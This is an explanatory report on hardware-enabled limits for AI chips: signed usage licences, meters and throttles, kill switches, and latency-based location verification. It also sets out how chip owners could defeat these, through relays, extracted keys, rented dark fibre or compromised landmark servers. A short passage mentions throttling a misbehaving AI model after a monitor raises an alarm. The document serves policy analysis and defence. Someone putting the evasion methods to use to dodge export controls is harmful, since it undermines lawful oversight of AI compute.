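# Hardware-enabled limits on AI compute: can a chip enforce a rule when nobody is watching?

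## What does it mean for a chip to enforce a limit by itself?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features that report or restrict how an owner uses an AI chip. Engineers build them into the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or the casing around it. Most exist only as designs, though a few of the parts they need are already on sale. Governments are mainly interested in using them to keep exported chips from unauthorized users and to check that a rival state keeps to an agreement about AI development.

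An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and the best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Their work is measured in operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. A training run is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers against huge quantities of data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. One H100 would need more than three hundred years to do that many, while ten thousand running at full speed would need about twelve days. Developers therefore wire chips together into clusters that work on a single job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*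 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical frontier cluster at more than 100,000 H100s and notes that the computation in the largest runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade.

Computing power is easier to govern than data and algorithms, which also matter to AI progress. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a file and nobody can tell how many copies exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that help: large runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; sellers can deny chips to particular buyers; and operations can be counted. The supply also depends on a few firms. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth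 memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that applies to those companies therefore covers nearly every new chip.

Export controls have little reach once a chip has been sold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggling case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) in which someone set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are an attempt to build the rule into the chip so that it still applies after the sale.

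Four mechanisms recur in the literature. A usage licence is a signed digital message that lets one chip do a stated amount of work, after which the chip slows or stops until another licence arrives. Location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, which sets an upper limit on the distance between them. A bandwidth limit lets a fixed group of chips, called a pod, exchange data at full speed but slows traffic with chips outside the pod, which makes it hard to combine many pods into one large training cluster. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, seals the AI chip in a protective casing with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which checks the AI chip's activity against rules that can change after the sale.

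### How a chip checks a message

All four rely on the same few cryptographic tools. Suppose an export authority wants to send a message to a chip in a data centre abroad: "Chip 4471 may keep running at full speed." The chip's owner controls the building, the network and the server that holds the chip, so every message has to go through the owner's equipment. The chip needs a way to tell the authority's message from one that the owner typed.

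The authority holds a signing key, a very large secret number. Software combines the key with the message to produce a short string, the signature, and the authority sends both. A second number, the public key, matches the first mathematically. Anyone who has the public key can check that this signature belongs to this exact message, and nobody can use it to make a new signature. Change 4471 to 4472 and the check fails. The public key needs no secrecy, but it does need a place where the owner cannot overwrite it, because an owner who swapped in a different public key could sign permissions at will. O'Gara and colleagues accordingly put it in memory that nobody can modify after manufacture. (A valid signature does not prevent the owner from playing back last month's message, so licence designs also number their messages.)

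The instructions for this check are in the firmware, so the obvious attack is to load firmware that skips it. Secure boot prevents this by checking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware each time the chip powers up. If the signature is wrong, the chip does not start. The root of trust performs the first check, before any firmware runs. It is a small part of the chip with its own secret key, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. An attacker who defeats it does not need to defeat anything else. The H100 already has a root of trust. According to a RAND description that Ansari summarises, Nvidia fuses the keys onto the GPU at manufacture.

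The chip also has to send messages to the authority. Say the authority wants to know whether chip 4471 is running the approved firmware. The chip holds a private key that is meant never to leave it, and the authority has the matching public key from the start. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs it with the private key and sends it to the authority, which checks the signature with the public key. Engineers call this attestation. It proves which firmware is on the chip, but not that the firmware is free of flaws, and the proof holds only while the private key stays secret. An owner who read the key out could copy it to another machine, which could then answer as chip 4471 from anywhere.

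If the authority needs to know about the owner's work, such as how many operations chip 4471 has done this month, the chip also needs a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system and, in principle, its owner, cannot access. Code inside it can keep the count and sign the total. The authority learns the total but nothing about the model or the data, and the owner cannot edit the total. Use at scale lags well behind the idea. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, which include every frontier training run, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

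### Limits that hold and limits that report

The same cryptography can support both self-enforcing limits and report-only mechanisms, and proposals often blur the difference. A limit is self-enforcing if the chip slows or stops even when everyone involved does nothing. If the chip carries on as before, the mechanism is report-only, meaning it produces information and leaves any action to people.

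The expiring licence passes the test because the chip throttles once its allowance runs out, whether the authority is inactive, has lost track of the chip, or is withholding renewal because it suspects the owner. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes this furthest, with thousands of small security blocks across the chip that each check separately for current authorisation. These differ from the "kill switches" that American politicians have been proposing in 2026, though people use the words interchangeably. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), officials must work out where an incident is coming from, choose an intervention that would halt it, and reach whoever controls that intervention before a kill switch can be used, so the system keeps running if nobody notices the incident.

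Location verification, in the form closest to adoption, does not make a chip enforce a limit by itself, though its supporters present it as enforcement. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is subtitled "Assessing Location Verification as an Export Control Enforcement Tool". It found that pinging chips would raise smugglers' costs and generate leads, which physical inspections would then follow up. A smuggled chip located in the wrong country would still work as well as before. The same is true of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in late 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location pings, all of which provide information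 without stopping the chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, likens hardware verification to the odometer, which made the used-car market work because sellers could prove a car's mileage. The comparison is apt, but it undercuts the enforcement label, because an odometer records a car's mileage without limiting it.

Location reporting can become a limit if the chip, rather than a government office, acts on the measurement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a region lock, under which a device shuts down unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorised landmark server.

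Ansari sorts twenty hardware-level mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and puts seven under enforcement. The enforcement mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable today work through people and paperwork: cloud companies closing accounts, export controls, the registration of training runs, and controls on chipmaking equipment. Ansari rates those that act inside the chip, such as off-switches, remote disablement and chip-level networking limits, as speculative or as needing research and development. The report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) aims to make violations hard to hide and explicitly leaves enforcement out of its scope.

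Self-enforcing chips also depend partly on people. Somebody issues the licences, and an issuer that renewed every licence automatically would limit nothing. The human decision comes before the work instead of after it. Aarne and Petrie consider the extreme case, chips that carry an agreed set of rules and operate with no further oversight, and conclude that in practice governments would still have to track them to some degree. They doubt that anyone could fully trust the tamper protection without occasional inspections. They add that some rules are hard to translate into anything a chip can check, since whether a computation is malicious often depends on what somebody later does with the result.

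### Why not wait for detection?

People argue for self-enforcing limits because they doubt both that violations would always be discovered in time and that somebody would then act. If both were certain, report-only mechanisms would be enough.

A dangerous project may go unseen. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists among its main threats a state running a project in secret data centres that the verifying authorities do not know exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that checking products on the market is not enough, because a developer can break a rule with a system it never releases. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had located the facilities of about 15 per cent of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to an owning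 company. Among the rest, somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. On paper, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the EU's threshold in twelve days. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden facilities will be the first part of any agreement to become unworkable, well before the monitoring of known sites does.

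Petrie and colleagues want automatic enforcement available for cases where deterrence fails because the violator does not care about punishment, as with a terrorist group, or is a state strong enough to resist it. Reporting a violation does little against either. Aarne and Petrie add the "missing chips problem", in which a government that has promised to follow the rules claims that some of its chips were lost, and nobody can prove otherwise. If those chips need licences, the other parties can stop issuing them, which makes the loss harmless whether or not it was genuine.

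A hidden chip can enforce a limit only if it has the mechanism built in. A secret data centre full of older chips sold without the mechanism remains unconstrained, and detection is the only option for those chips.

Aarne and Petrie are cautious about the strongest version of the motive, that a brief breach could be decisive before anyone can react. If states believed that, they write, agreements that rely on verification alone would be unstable and dangerous. But if checks ran in near-real time, a breach would have to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. Their argument applies only to chips under verification, not to chips nobody has found.

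The word "self-enforcing" has an older meaning in game theory, where it describes an agreement that each party prefers to keep so long as the others keep it, with no outside enforcer. Aarne and Petrie work through this sense as well, with a model of two rival blocs. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race to build advanced AI at 0. Winning is worth U(W), an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe for both with probability P(doom), and the bloc that cheats first wins with probability P(W|D) if catastrophe does not intervene. Neither bloc gains by cheating as long as

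U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only for a bloc that expects to win at least 74 per cent of the time. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which the authors concede can make cheating look less tempting than it is.

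The two senses can conflict, because a limit that holds by itself inside the chip may lead to a treaty that does not hold by itself between states. Under a report-only agreement, a bloc that catches the other cheating can drop its own restraint at once, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. Under chip-enforced rules, a bloc that has secretly learned to break the mechanism can exceed the limit while its rival's chips still obey it. This raises its chance of winning and, by the inequality above, its temptation to cheat. For that reason Aarne and Petrie, two of the main proponents of rule-enforcing hardware, judge that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable.

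### Who the attacker is

Much of this hardware is already in everyday use, and its defenders like to say so. The difference lies in whom it defends against.

On an iPhone, security hardware stops people installing unauthorised apps. The main attackers are thieves and malware writers, and most owners are glad of the protection. Google uses similar hardware to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Google owns the machines, and the attacker is an intruder. Many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating, which is closer to the case of AI chips because the attacker is the machine's owner. Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock features of processors they already have, is closer still. In these last two cases, the worst the attacker can do is cheat at a game or avoid a fee.

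When a chip limits AI computing, the attacker is its owner, who can work on it in person for as long as necessary and may be a government. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security work has mostly aimed to protect users from outsiders, and that restricting the user requires a different threat model. CNAS notes that commercial products are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

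How strong the protection must be depends on the chip's owner. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, distinguishes three settings. It uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a regulation. In a minimally adversarial setting, adversaries spend little and are very averse to discovery. An example would be a cloud company with a reputation and a government contract to lose. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught, like a state that has signed an agreement and intends to cheat on it. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not mind who finds out, like a buyer of smuggled chips in a country beyond the reach of the seller's courts.

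An adversary's fear of discovery matters as much as its budget. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that somebody opened it, can restrain the first two kinds of adversary if inspectors visit occasionally. Ansari recommends this standard for AI chips, on the model of nuclear safeguards, over any attempt at absolute tamper-proofing. It does not restrain an open adversary, because inspectors will never get in to see the broken seal. In that case the hardware has to disable itself or wipe its keys as soon as someone breaks into it. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

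## How does a usage licence make a chip stop when permission runs out?

A licensing scheme has three parts: the licence, a meter inside the chip that counts down the licence's allowance, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the count reaches zero. An issuer, such as an export authority, keeps the signing key and decides whether each chip gets another licence. The chip needs no connection to the issuer while it works, which is why engineers call the scheme offline licensing. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes similar licences for AI agents, requires that nothing that happens at working speed depend on reaching the people who sign.

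Two reports published in January 2024 proposed such licences for AI chips, one by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND and one by Aarne, Fist and Withers at CNAS. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) then turned the idea into a specific design, the simplest scheme that a firmware update might add to chips already on the market.

### One licence from request to halt

The owner of chip 4471 reads the chip's number, sends it to the issuer and asks for permission to keep using the chip. This can be done by email, so the data centre itself doesn't need an internet connection. The issuer checks that the owner is allowed to have the chip, then creates a file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance, which in Petrie's example is 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The issuer signs the file and returns it, and the owner loads it into the chip's memory.

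When the chip starts, secure boot checks the firmware, which then looks for a licence and checks four things. The licence's device number has to match the chip's own. Its serial number has to be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used. Its allowance has to be sensible, so a negative one fails. Finally, its signature has to match the issuer's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so secure boot would detect if an owner replaced it.

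If the licence passes, the firmware writes the licence's serial number into permanent memory and credits the meter. The chip then works normally while the meter falls with every cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing.

Without the device number, an owner could obtain a licence for one chip and load it into thousands. The serial number is meant to stop the owner reusing an old licence. Because the number rises with each new licence, the chip has to remember only the highest one it has accepted, which saves memory. As a result, an owner who loads licence 12 before licence 11 can no longer use licence 11.

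That single stored number is hard to protect. If it sits in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the contents, use up a licence and write the old contents back. Signing the record does not help, since the old record also has a valid signature. Petrie therefore suggests fuses, tiny elements in the chip that a current can change permanently. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If a chip has 100 and each licence uses one, it can accept a new licence at most about once every 18 days over a five-year life.

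Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number for each request and accept only a signature on that number. The chip then doesn't have to protect a record of past licences, but the owner has to get a message from the chip before every renewal.

Petrie's licences expire with use rather than on a date, because an offline chip relies on its owner for the date and so cannot enforce a calendar deadline. An owner can therefore stockpile numbered licences and use them after the issuer has stopped granting any. To address this, Petrie proposes that the issuer require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before granting more.

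### What the meter counts

Arithmetic operations are the closest measure of what regulators care about, because legal thresholds such as the EU's are totals of operations. But they are awkward to count, because an H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A budget in operations therefore needs a rule for converting between number formats, or owners will choose whichever format uses up the least of the budget.

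O'Gara and colleagues also mention memory traffic as a unit. Large models spend much of their time moving data, so traffic follows their work fairly well, but a programmer can reduce it by recalculating values instead of fetching them. Energy use is hard to avoid because every operation takes some energy, but the amount varies with temperature, voltage and chip generation.

Ansari cites RAND's observation that H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and power, which a licence could cap, but says on-chip metering of operations still needs research and development. Both can be true because a counter that helps an engineer tune a program doesn't have to withstand an owner who wants it to read low, as a licence counter would.

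Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace everything a chip does, for four reasons. Cycles are close to running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. The aim was only to turn chips on or off, so a finer measure would add little. Every AI chip can already count its cycles. Chips also probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and treat a disagreement as a sign of tampering. Petrie adds that this comparison will deter tampering only if the owner loses something when the clocks disagree, such as the rest of the current allowance.

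At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a realistic speed for an H100, the example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts just under a week. In that time the chip could do up to 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or a small fraction of that if its program is badly written, and both would use the same number of cycles. The licence therefore limits how long the owner can use the chip, while the amount of work done in that time depends on the owner's program. The cycle count also doesn't show whether the chip is training a model or doing another job. Adding up the operations in one training run across thousands of chips is a separate problem.

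### Slowing and stopping

Petrie's chip stops completely when its licence runs out. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity, which would be less disruptive for a law-abiding owner who misses a renewal.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) worked out how to slow a chip by degrees. With two colleagues at Princeton, they ran language-model workloads on a simulated Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, and cut back one resource at a time. The workloads covered prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, and decode, in which it produces the answer piece by piece.

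Shrinking the chip's main shared cache (a store of recently used data) to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by up to 80 per cent and left decode almost untouched. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode speed by 80 per cent and hardly affected prefill. A throttle that must work on every kind of job therefore needs either several controls together or a slower clock, which affects everything. The added circuits are tiny, and after a cut the chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

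Ma and Forzani aimed to restrain a misbehaving AI model after a trusted monitor raises the alarm, not to enforce a licence. They tested models answering prompts, not models in training. An expired licence could still trigger the same controls, but an 80 per cent slowdown is a weak penalty for a large fleet. An owner of 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 20,000 running at full speed.

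### One check in firmware, or thousands in the circuits

Petrie's 2024 design needs a chip that verifies its firmware, refuses older versions of it, and has some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. If the chip accepted older versions, an owner could reinstall firmware from before the licensing scheme, which still has a valid manufacturer's signature. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 meets all these needs, though it is unclear from the brief how much secure memory is free. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment within a year at best. The job looked simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to its products in 2021, because a licence check does not have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing.

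The weakness is that the whole chip depends on one check in one place. Petrie accepted that the firmware version would be open to physical attack but hoped such attacks would be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's design from the following year, puts the check in thousands of small security blocks. Each block has its own random-number generator, its own counter and a copy of the issuer's public key wired into the circuit. It also handles a simple task the chip needs, such as addition or sending data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address.

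Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner forwards to the issuer to sign. A valid signature adds to the block's allowance, and the block subtracts one for each operation it lets through. When the allowance runs out, the addition or switching that the block controls stops. Breaking a few blocks doesn't help an attacker, because one faulty part spoils the whole computation. The attacker has to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the working circuits that the designer deliberately placed beside them.

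| | Firmware licensing (2024) | Embedded off-switches (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Once, in firmware | In thousands of separate circuits |
| What defeats an old licence | A rising serial number in permanent memory | A new random number for each licence |
| What the meter counts | Clock cycles | Operations that each block lets through |
| When the power goes off | The chip loses its remaining allowance | The chip loses its remaining allowance |
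| Which chips can have it | New chips, and older ones whose owners install the update | Only chips designed with the blocks |
| Time to first use | Up to a year, at best | Several years of design and manufacture |

Petrie originally hoped that firmware licences and later hardware licences could share a format, so that the issuer could keep the same procedures. The main 2025 design makes this harder because the issuer has to sign a separate random number for every block instead of one numbered file per chip.

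The claim that the blocks take up little room is fairly well supported. A compact signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which the paper rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The paper presents this as a share of the chip's area, but it is a share of the transistors. Logic usually takes more room per transistor than the memory that fills much of a modern chip, and the calculation leaves out the wiring that brings random numbers out and licences back. Even if the true share of the area were four times as high, it would be 2 per cent.

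Other drawbacks could matter more. The blocks complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop a legitimate customer's work. Each renewal also sends data out of the data centre. The paper's estimate is about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is consistent with roughly a thousand blocks. A chip with ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Companies that isolate their data centres to prevent leaks may object to either amount.

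### How much a fleet can do after renewals stop

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) describes offline licensing as a way for governments to halt large AI projects even after the chips are in use. The halt is not immediate, because once the issuer stops renewing licences, each chip keeps running until its current allowance is used up. A large fleet can do a great deal of computation in that time.

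The amount is the number of chips, multiplied by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the time left on their licences. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips that each manage 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and achieve 40 per cent of that, with 30 days of licence left. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

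That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It also equals the threshold above which the former US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model to the government, as O'Gara and colleagues note. An owner who learned that no more licences were coming could still train a model of that size from scratch, or finish a half-completed training run in two weeks.

Shorter licences reduce the total in proportion. The same fleet can do 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations with a week left and 3.5 × 10²⁴ with a day left. Licences would have to last less than three days to keep the total under the EU's threshold, or about seven hours for a million chips. The safe length of a licence therefore shrinks as fleets grow and chips get faster.

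If chips renew on different days, the average chip has only half a licence left when the issuer stops, which halves the total. Saved-up licences increase it. The 40 per cent efficiency is a guess, and the owner can improve on it if the meter counts clock cycles. Software that reached 80 per cent would double the work done on the same licences. A meter that counted operations would fix the total in advance, which is the best argument for using one despite its complications.

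If a chip only slows down when its licence runs out, its owner can keep computing at the lower speed indefinitely. After an 80 per cent slowdown, the fleet of 100,000 chips would still pass the EU's threshold in about two weeks. Even at 1 per cent of normal speed, it would pass the threshold in under ten months, provided the owner could keep the chips working together. For fleets of this size, a complete halt is much safer.

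Hourly licences would allow almost no work after permission is withdrawn, but every chip would need a new licence each hour. A failed server at the issuer or a cut cable would then stop lawful work too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact, by satellite or by carrying storage devices if necessary. It also recommends keeping several backups of the signing keys in different places, because destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently.

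Memory is also a constraint. The version of the security block that uses stored counters needs about 2,000 fuses for five years of daily licences, far more than Petrie expected to find unused on existing chips.

Long licences also have a practical problem, because a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. If a machine with a 30-day licence crashes on the second day, its owner loses four weeks of use and needs a new licence immediately. Owners will therefore want spare licences, which would create the stockpile the issuer is trying to prevent. Licences lasting a few days look like the least bad choice. With three-day licences, the fleet in the example could still do about 10²⁵ operations after a refusal, enough to finish a large run that was already well under way.

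### What Intel sold

Intel On Demand, the paid unlocking service for server processors, was technically close to Petrie's scheme. According to Intel's documentation, each licence contains the processor's protected number and a 64-bit number of its own. The processor stores a count of licences that "always goes up". Its meter adds up powered-on time, by default in steps of one second, and never runs backwards. The processor can sign measurements of both records for a remote computer to check. Its permanent memory is also limited, and flags warn when that memory reaches 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the updates it can take. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* tells administrators to read the processor's number, download an activation key and upload it to the server.

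Intel's licensing scheme was similar but did not throttle the processor. It locked only extras, such as circuits that speed up compression or balance network traffic, and the rest of the processor worked without a licence. Customers could unlock features permanently with a single payment. The metered version, which Intel describes as pay-per-use, billed customers but did not cut them off when an allowance ran out.

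Intel appears to have given up on its On Demand service. According to TechSpot, the service's public code was archived on 10 November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that customers were annoyed at paying to activate circuits already inside processors they had bought, and doubts that the service was ever widely adopted. Neither outlet reports that anyone broke the lock. On Demand is therefore decent evidence that a chipmaker can put device-bound licences, counters and meters into a commercial product, but poor evidence that customers will accept them. An AI chip licence would also lock the whole chip, not just some of its circuits.

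### Has anyone built one for an AI chip?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working usage licence for an AI chip. In April, Ansari listed hardware-enforced licensing as one of four mechanisms that most deserve investment soon. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that three already include firmware-based licensing.

The nearest thing to a prototype of a usage licence is a kill switch. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents chip-design code for a switch added to two open-source GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests, the circuit accepted a genuine 64-byte command, rejected a replayed one, and turned computing off and on. Checking a command took about 1,376 cycles, and the cryptographic circuit would take up less than a millionth of a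 GPU's area.

Forzani's GPU has several of the parts a licence needs, but like anything with a kill switch, it runs until a command arrives, so an owner can keep it running by blocking the command. In September, *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) reported on Nvidia's Sentry, which is even less like a licence because it quarantines AI agents that cross security boundaries and does not ration the chip's use.

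One reason for the gap is that outsiders cannot build Petrie's scheme on the chips it was meant for. An H100 starts only with firmware that Nvidia has approved, which would stop an owner from removing a licence check but also stops researchers from adding one. They have to work with simulators and open-source designs instead. In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, but that remains untested unless Nvidia has tried it privately.

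## How can a chip prove where it is, and does that limit anything?

An issuer that wants to refuse licences to chips in a forbidden country has to know which chips are there, and it cannot rely on the owner's word. The best-developed method is to time the chip's replies to landmark servers. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made the case for checking AI chips this way, and most later work builds on it.

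### One exchange with a landmark

Suppose chip 4471 should be in Tokyo and the export authority has a landmark server in Osaka. The landmark generates a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock, then checks the signature against the public key it holds for chip 4471. Because the number is different every time, the owner cannot prepare the reply in advance.

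The signal has travelled the distance twice, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the signal went by fibre, the limit is about 1,000 km. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to the first figure or 100 km to the second.

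The result is a circle on the map, centred on the landmark, with the chip somewhere inside it. A second landmark gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. More landmarks can shrink this area, but a distant one often adds nothing because its circle is large enough to contain a nearer landmark's entire circle.

IAPS worked through two cases with real network measurements. A signal between data centres in Osaka and Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which at fibre speed gives a circle with a radius of 933 km that does not reach China. Between Osaka and Shanghai the signal took 24.24 milliseconds, giving a radius of 4,848 km, which covers most of East Asia. In the second case, the owner has failed to prove that the chip is outside China, though it could be.

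The speed of light in a vacuum is the safe speed to use because no signal can beat it. But at that speed the Tokyo chip's circle grows to about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a lawful chip in Tokyo would fail the test. After trying the vacuum speed on real measurements, IAPS thought it might fail lawful chips more than half the time. Using the speed of light in fibre clears many more of them, but it means trusting that no owner has a radio or laser link faster than fibre.

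### What an owner can fake

Suppose the owner secretly moves chip 4471 to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary computer in Tokyo to handle its messages. The Tokyo computer receives the landmark's random number but cannot sign it, because the private key is inside the chip. It has to forward the number to Shanghai, wait for the signature and pass it back to Osaka, which makes the round trip longer. Any relay or deliberate delay has the same effect, and a longer round trip widens the circle in which the chip could be.

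All this depends on the private key staying in the chip. With a copy of the key, the computer in Tokyo could reply on time, and the delay would not reveal that the chip had moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks. In their program, different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it, and that order serves as a fingerprint. On 24 rented H200s, the H100's successor, one run matched a fingerprint to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better of two runs matched every chip. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1 per cent faster would save 29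 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, measured along the fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem and say they have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes.

Added delay can still mislead a scheme that estimates a chip's location rather than setting an upper limit on its distance. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. It gives the example of a chip that belongs in Gdansk, Poland, but is about 100 km away in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A little extra delay produces a circle of possible locations that covers both cities. The chip passes if the regulator checks only that Gdansk is inside the circle, but not if the circle must exclude all of Russia. The second test is the useful one for export controls, and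 it means treating every slow reply as a failure to prove location.

Making a chip look closer is harder but possible if the regulator has tuned the system to ordinary internet traffic. An unsigned implementation memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends that landmarks measure how long signals take to travel between them, then fit a curve that converts delay into distance, set so that about 95 per cent of the measurements fall below it. This makes the circles smaller, but the limit then depends on what is normal for the network instead of on physics, so an owner with an unusually fast line can beat it. IAPS estimates that renting a strand of dark fibre (cable that has been laid but is not in use) costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. That is not much for an owner with thousands of AI chips.

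The owner could also attack the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng and colleagues, describes a method designed to give reliable results even when some participants lie. Landmarks inside a restricted country would locate chips there more precisely, but that country's security services could easily gain access to them.

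### Slow networks and nearby borders

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a 356-millisecond round trip shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement does not narrow down the chip's location.

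Some of this delay is temporary congestion. The *Location Verification for AI Chips* memo suggests sending about 20 signals in a row and keeping the fastest, because congestion can only add time. It also suggests flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. But repetition does not help if a data centre's traffic always takes a detour. Every chip in the building would then keep failing the check, and the remedy is a landmark with a more direct connection to that building.

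The test is stricter near a border, because a landmark can clear a chip only if its circle stops short of the restricted country. If the landmark is 50 km from the border and signals travel at fibre speed, the whole exchange, including the chip's signing time, has to finish within half a millisecond. The memo therefore recommends an especially dense network of landmarks in South Korea and Taiwan.

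### Chips that cannot reply

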